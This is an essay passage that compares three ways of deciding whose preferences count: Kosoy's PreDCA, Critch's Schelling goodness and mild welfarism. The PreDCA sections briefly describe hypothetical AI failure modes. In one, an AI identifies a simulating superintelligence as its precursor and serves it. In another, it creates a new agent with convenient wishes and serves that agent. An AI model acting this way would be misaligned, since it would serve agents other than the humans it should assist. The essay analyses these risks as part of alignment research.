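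*Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow 2014) gives a better reason for excluding natural selection. Dennett holds that we can fully understand evolution only by taking the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". Von Bülow agrees that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in evolution, but argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because she simply does what she "desires". But to explain why a man carries an umbrella on a dry day, we need his mistaken belief that it will rain as well as his desire to stay dry.

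We could therefore count a preference only if beliefs help to explain how the system pursues it. Natural selection would fail this condition, and so would a single cell in the Game of Life. But a thermostat seems to meet it. If a faulty sensor makes the thermostat heat a room that is already warm, "it believes the room is cold" explains this quite well. We could instead require autonomy, which is stricter. Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give something moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. A thermostat presumably isn't autonomous, since somebody else sets its target. But either condition would still be a dividing line, which the weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

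## Can the agents that count be picked out first?

If we can't avoid a dividing line, we could draw it before defining value and justify where we draw it. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes that an AI should serve only agents who could have prevented it from existing. Andrew Critch looks for norms that members of any successful civilisation would recognise. Mild welfarism counts only preferences that someone can consciously experience.

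### Who could have stopped the machine?

Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance"), concerns an AI that has to find out whom to assist. The AI starts with hypotheses about the physical universe but no list of people. For each hypothesis, it works out which programs the universe is running, which of them are agents, what those agents want, and which of them could have prevented the AI from existing. It then picks out the humans among that last group and acts on a combination of their utility functions.

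The method for finding programs comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They object to dividing the universe into agent and environment, because no observer has a special place in the laws of physics. An agent that relies on this division needs extra rules to locate its sensors and outputs in the universe, and these rules probably take longer to describe than the laws of physics. With little data, such an agent would find it about as plausible that it was a random clump of dust in space as that it was a robot.

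Their own hypotheses cover the outputs of programs as well as physical facts. To test whether a program is running, we suppose its output had been different and ask whether anything physical would have to change. Suppose a computer has worked out that the thousandth prime number is 7,919 and printed the result. A different output would have meant a different printout, so the program counts as running. If the universe contained no trace of the output, the program wouldn't count as running. This improves on tests that need somebody to choose a candidate first, because the candidates are programs and nobody has to say which cells belong to them.

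Kosoy then scores each program against a utility function U by comparing its policy with random ones:

g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U)

If only one random policy in 2²⁰, or about a million, does as well as the program, the score is 20 bits. Suppose Ann can make tea or coffee at breakfast, and makes tea ten days in a row. If U favours tea, a policy that tosses a coin each morning has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well as she does, so she scores 10 bits. If U favours coffee, every policy does at least as well, so she scores zero. The score therefore excludes the interpretation that Ann wants coffee and always fails to get it. This assumes that agents do better than chance, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

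Kosoy chooses between utility functions by subtracting the length in bits of U's shortest description from the score. This is meant to penalise a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the program does, but the penalty may be too small. Suppose a thermostat with a 100-bit program makes 1,000 decisions to switch the heating on or off.

| | Score if random policies toss a coin each time | Length of U | Difference |
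|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the room near 20 degrees" | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| "Do exactly what this program does" | 1,000 | 110 | 890 |

The 300 is invented, but the second row follows from the set-up, since a coin matches all 1,000 decisions with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The trivial utility function wins, and its lead grows as we observe more decisions. One reader of the proposal raised this worry about his own brain, which must have a finite description no matter how many things he does.

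The problem goes away if we favour short programs when drawing the random policies. The thermostat's own program then has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so no utility function can give it a score much above 100. The trivial utility function scores about −10, and the real goal can still reach 50. Whether the thermostat wants a warm room therefore depends on which policies we compare it with.

### Precursors and impostors

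An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's code from running. The programmer is a precursor because she could have deleted the file. Her grandmother is one too, because she could have chosen not to have children. Kosoy notes that the test may count every human who ever lived, and perhaps some of their hominid ancestors. To find the user, she suggests looking for the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI, such as someone who can see every symbol on its display.

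Fixed laws cause trouble here too. If a hypothesis implies that the programmer builds the AI, then supposing she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the test can't be applied. Kosoy proposes using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her decision open, provided they aren't much more complex to describe. This may well work, but the programmer then has alternatives only because a description is vague. We would also have to decide how much vagueness to allow.

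The AI might identify the wrong agent as its precursor. Kosoy and Appel describe a hypothetical universe where a superintelligent agent simulates the AI's surroundings. If the AI came to believe it lived in such a simulation, it would treat the simulator as its precursor and serve it. Kosoy wants the AI to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This requires a classifier that labels humans "benign", simulators "malign" and other creatures in the AI's past "irrelevant". She suggests using the intelligence score, the computing power available to each agent and a rough model of humans from neuroscience, but says she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier.

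*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a model of human thinking probably wouldn't help much, because simulators could resemble humans very closely. It also objects that the test for running programs actually finds programs whose outputs the universe has information about. It gives the example of two programs, one trying to prove a set of axioms consistent and the other trying to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other can't. So even if only one is running, changing the other's output would change the physical world, and both pass the test.

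This seems a serious objection for anyone who wants to add up preferences. A program could always make the opposite choice to Ann's. Even if nobody runs it, anyone who knows what Ann does knows what it would do. If it passes the test, it scores 10 bits for wanting coffee, and the mirror-image Ann again counts as a separate agent.

The critique mentions two further difficulties. The framework doesn't define how many copies of a program are running, so it doesn't determine whether two robots with the same program and the same experiences are one agent or two. It also lets an agent place only positive value on a program's being run, so it can't express a preference that nobody run a simulation of torture. Kosoy, reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after it appeared, called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She said every solution she knew meant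 accepting something philosophically strange. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames the proposal "Physicalist Superimitation" and still describes it as hypothetical.

Even if all this worked, being a precursor would be an odd reason for counting morally. A saboteur who tried to destroy the AI and failed is as much a precursor as the people who built it. A child born after the AI starts running isn't a precursor, because she couldn't have prevented it from running, so her wishes count only if earlier people care about them. Kosoy includes the restriction because the AI could otherwise create a new agent with convenient wishes and serve that agent instead. This is a good reason for a safety measure, but it doesn't show that the child's wishes matter less.

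### What would everyone say that everyone would say?

Critch's essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* starts with the kind of puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but haven't set a place or time, and both know that all the phones are down. Most people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each goes there because the other will expect to be expected there.

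Critch applies the same idea to moral questions. Take a population P and a question Q with fixed answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?" The *Schelling answer* S(P, Q) is the answer that members of P would most commonly give if:

- they answered separately, with little or no communication;
- each was trying to give the most common answer;
- all of this was common knowledge among them.

Under these conditions, a slight lead for one answer tends to grow, because everyone who notices it has a reason to choose that answer. Critch expects larger populations to agree more reliably, since individual quirks matter less and people are more willing to take part when they expect to succeed.

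The answers concern only whether something counts for or against an action, so "stealing is bad" allows for exceptions. Critch also says that "X is Schelling-good" doesn't mean "X is good". He describes communities he knew growing up where nearly everyone would have picked "bad" as the expected answer about premarital sex, while most people were having it. He takes this to show that people can recognise a norm without following it. It also shows why someone who defines value by agreement should be careful with Schelling answers, since these people might have agreed to a quite different rule if they had discussed what they wanted.

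### Choosing the population

The answer depends on who belongs to P. A Parisian reader of the essay thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, which suggests that a group of Parisians might not meet at the Eiffel Tower. Critch's main population is "cosmically general" and includes the members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. They share no history or landmarks, only the question, their ability to reason about one another, and whatever it takes for a civilisation to survive and grow.

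Critch defines stealing in terms meant to suit all of them. To steal is to violate the resource boundaries of something capable of mutual coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He then argues as follows:

1. Any group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay put, so most civilisations, weighted by population, would develop norms against stealing.
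2. A civilisation whose norm was "stealing is good" would have to spend a great deal on guarding everything from everyone. It could avoid this only by having no separate plans or by changing what "stealing" means.
3. This difference is easy to notice, so members of very different civilisations would notice it and expect others to do so too.
4. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer on which they would converge.

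He adds that the norm is useful at every scale, from cells to groups of civilisations. Such norms help civilisations grow, so more of the population will hold them.

Much of the argument's strength comes from the definition of stealing, which already includes violating a boundary, lacking permission and causing disruption. Critch accepts that the basic argument is thoroughly "baked" in this way. He thinks the interesting part is how a simple argument leads everyone to expect the same answer from everyone else. In the discussion, he explains that he arrived at stealing through his work on boundaries, having noticed that agents "almost tautologically" persist where others tend to respect their boundaries. That is a fair account of where the norm comes from. But we can't learn which boundaries matter by asking the population this question, because the question already specifies them.

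Two people could also imagine different populations. Critch suggests asking the members of a proposed population which populations they would consider general, averaging their answers, and repeating the step with the new population. Suppose all civilisations are either traders or conquerors, and traders think that 80% are traders while conquerors think that 40% are. If we start with half of each, the average view is 60% traders, the next round gives 64%, and the figure settles at two-thirds. But if conquerors think that only 10% are traders, it settles at one-third. The result doesn't depend on our starting guess, but it does depend on what we suppose traders and conquerors believe. Critch claims only a better-than-even chance that a population someone chose in good faith would yield "stealing is bad".

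### Bacteria, conquerors and coding agents

One commenter objected that a civilisation that robs outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural, because the question combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from others. Such a civilisation might also choose a different population, based on success at being a civilisation like itself. The commenter also thought that, if we weight beings by the resources they command, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to single powers that have consumed their home planet.

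Critch agreed that the question is worth splitting, but not that robbing outsiders would turn out to be good. He argued that stealing between groups is stealing at the next scale up, where the groups are members of something larger that can also thrive on trade or perish from conflict. He conceded that robbing outsiders might be better than robbing one's own group. This reply is reasonable for groups that have to live together, but it doesn't deal with the weighting, and a power that owns its whole planet may have no neighbours to trade with. Critch could leave out bacteria because they can't answer the question at all, but then the population consists of beings that can reason about norms, however much of the world's resources the others hold.

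Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that he "kills" and "steals from" AI coding agents all the time, by stopping those that go wrong and reclaiming their resources. A whole civilisation might work this way, with countless agents serving one central intelligence. Such a civilisation might think that stealing is good because asking permission wastes time, or the issue might never arise. Dai concluded that the claim "stealing is bad" depends on features of human life, such as our inability to make agents that share our values.

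Critch replied by asking how often Dai takes a coding agent's output, counted per *token*, the small unit of text the program produces. If Dai steps in after more than half the tokens, it is strange to call the program an agent in its own right, and more natural to draw the boundary around the larger system that includes him. We don't say that someone steals from a company's server when it sends him text word by word. Dai doubted that this mattered much to his point that other civilisations may not care about the question.

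The reply fits the server well, but it also implies that a master who takes everything a slave produces, as soon as he produces it, isn't stealing from him. By the same reasoning, it would be more natural to treat the slave as part of the master's household. The taking isn't stealing under the wording of Critch's definition either, because the slave knows exactly who will control what he makes, so nothing upsets his expectations. Critch deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism from stealing on these grounds. The definition therefore gives the least protection to people who have had the most taken from them, though Critch could condemn slavery under some other norm, and surely would.

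In the discussion, a commenter raised a version of this problem with Critch, suggesting that the population would approve of exploiting sentient beings who have no power and no powerful defenders. Critch speculated that it wouldn't, because sentient beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. That is a good reason for a civilisation to protect weaker civilisations, but a weaker reason to protect mice, because civilisations don't expect to become mice.

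### Only preferences that someone can notice

Mild welfarism allows that plants, thermostats and AI models may have preferences, but denies that unconscious preferences matter. A preference counts if a conscious being could experience it, even if the being isn't experiencing it at the moment. For example, someone absorbed in a book isn't thinking about her wish to stay alive, but she would become aware of it if the building caught fire.

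The argument starts from the premises that only welfare matters and that someone's welfare in a situation is the strength of her preference for it. The strength of a preference is how strongly it tends to attract attention when it is at stake. If a system can't pay attention to its preferences, they all have zero strength, as if it were completely indifferent. The argument then relies on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Anything that controls its attention with such a model is conscious, so the preferences that matter are the conscious ones.

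This would exclude natural selection, which has no attention to direct, and an ordinary thermostat. But attention seems a poor measure of a preference's strength, even in people. An itch attracts more attention than a pension, yet few people would give up their pension to be rid of an itch. The theory refers to what a preference *tends* to do when it is at stake. This helps with the wish to stay alive but less with the pension, since people can lose much of a pension through small charges without noticing.

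A critic asked about an AI that could work on many problems at once and had no need to focus, and argued that it would be odd if our preferences mattered only because our minds are too limited to attend to everything. The theory's defender answered that being unable to focus is also a limitation, and that a powerful AI would probably develop attention because it is so useful. A bird may have wings because its ancestors couldn't run fast enough, he said, but it really can fly. His answer explains how a limitation can produce an ability, but not why this ability should decide whose preferences count.

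The restriction also replaces the question of which structures have preferences that matter with the question of which structures have a model of their own attention. A physical description doesn't label those structures either. The board of Alma, Bram and Cleo's firm can discuss only a few topics at each meeting, so it keeps an agenda, which it reviews periodically to see whether the important topics are getting enough time. The agenda is a simplified model of what the firm attends to, and the board uses it to direct that attention. Most people would say that the firm still isn't conscious. They may be right, but they would be relying on something other than the theory, or on a stricter idea of what counts as a model. And if Graziano's theory is wrong, we need another way to find the conscious systems before we can add anything up.

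### Where each filter gets its verdict

| | PreDCA | Schelling goodness | Mild welfarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | agents and their goals have a simple mathematical description | very different civilisations notice the same simple arguments | attention measures how strong a preference is |
| A mouse | "irrelevant", if the classifier works as intended | gives no answer, and may be unable to own anything | counts if it has a model of its attention |
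| A child born after the AI starts | counts only if earlier people care about her | belongs to the population once she can reason about norms | counts once she is conscious |
| A firm | could be a precursor, so the classifier has to reject it | a group with boundaries, so others can steal from it | depends on what counts as a model of attention |

PreDCA's technical parts contain few moral judgements. People with different values could agree on whether a program is running, how many random policies it beats and whether it could have prevented the AI, once they had settled the definitions. The moral judgement enters with the classifier. Someone who thinks that animals matter could change the animals' label from "irrelevant" to "benign" and leave the rest of the proposal as it is. The proposal might then serve mice as well as people, but it provides no way to determine which label is right.

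In Critch's account, the judgement enters earlier, in the choice of population. The population is made up of successful civilisations, and norms that help civilisations grow have more supporters in it, so it unsurprisingly favours cooperation and trade. Critch pays attention to the population's answers because most agents with goals benefit from being able to cooperate with others. This gives a conqueror a reason to learn the norms, but it doesn't show him that they are good, and Critch doesn't say it does.

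The judgement in mild welfarism is explicit in the premise that only welfare matters and the claim that a preference matters only if someone can attend to it. Anyone who accepts both has already excluded the thermostat, with or without Graziano's theory. But unlike the other two, the theory lets people who accept the premises and disagree about mice study how a mouse directs its attention instead of arguing about whether mice matter.
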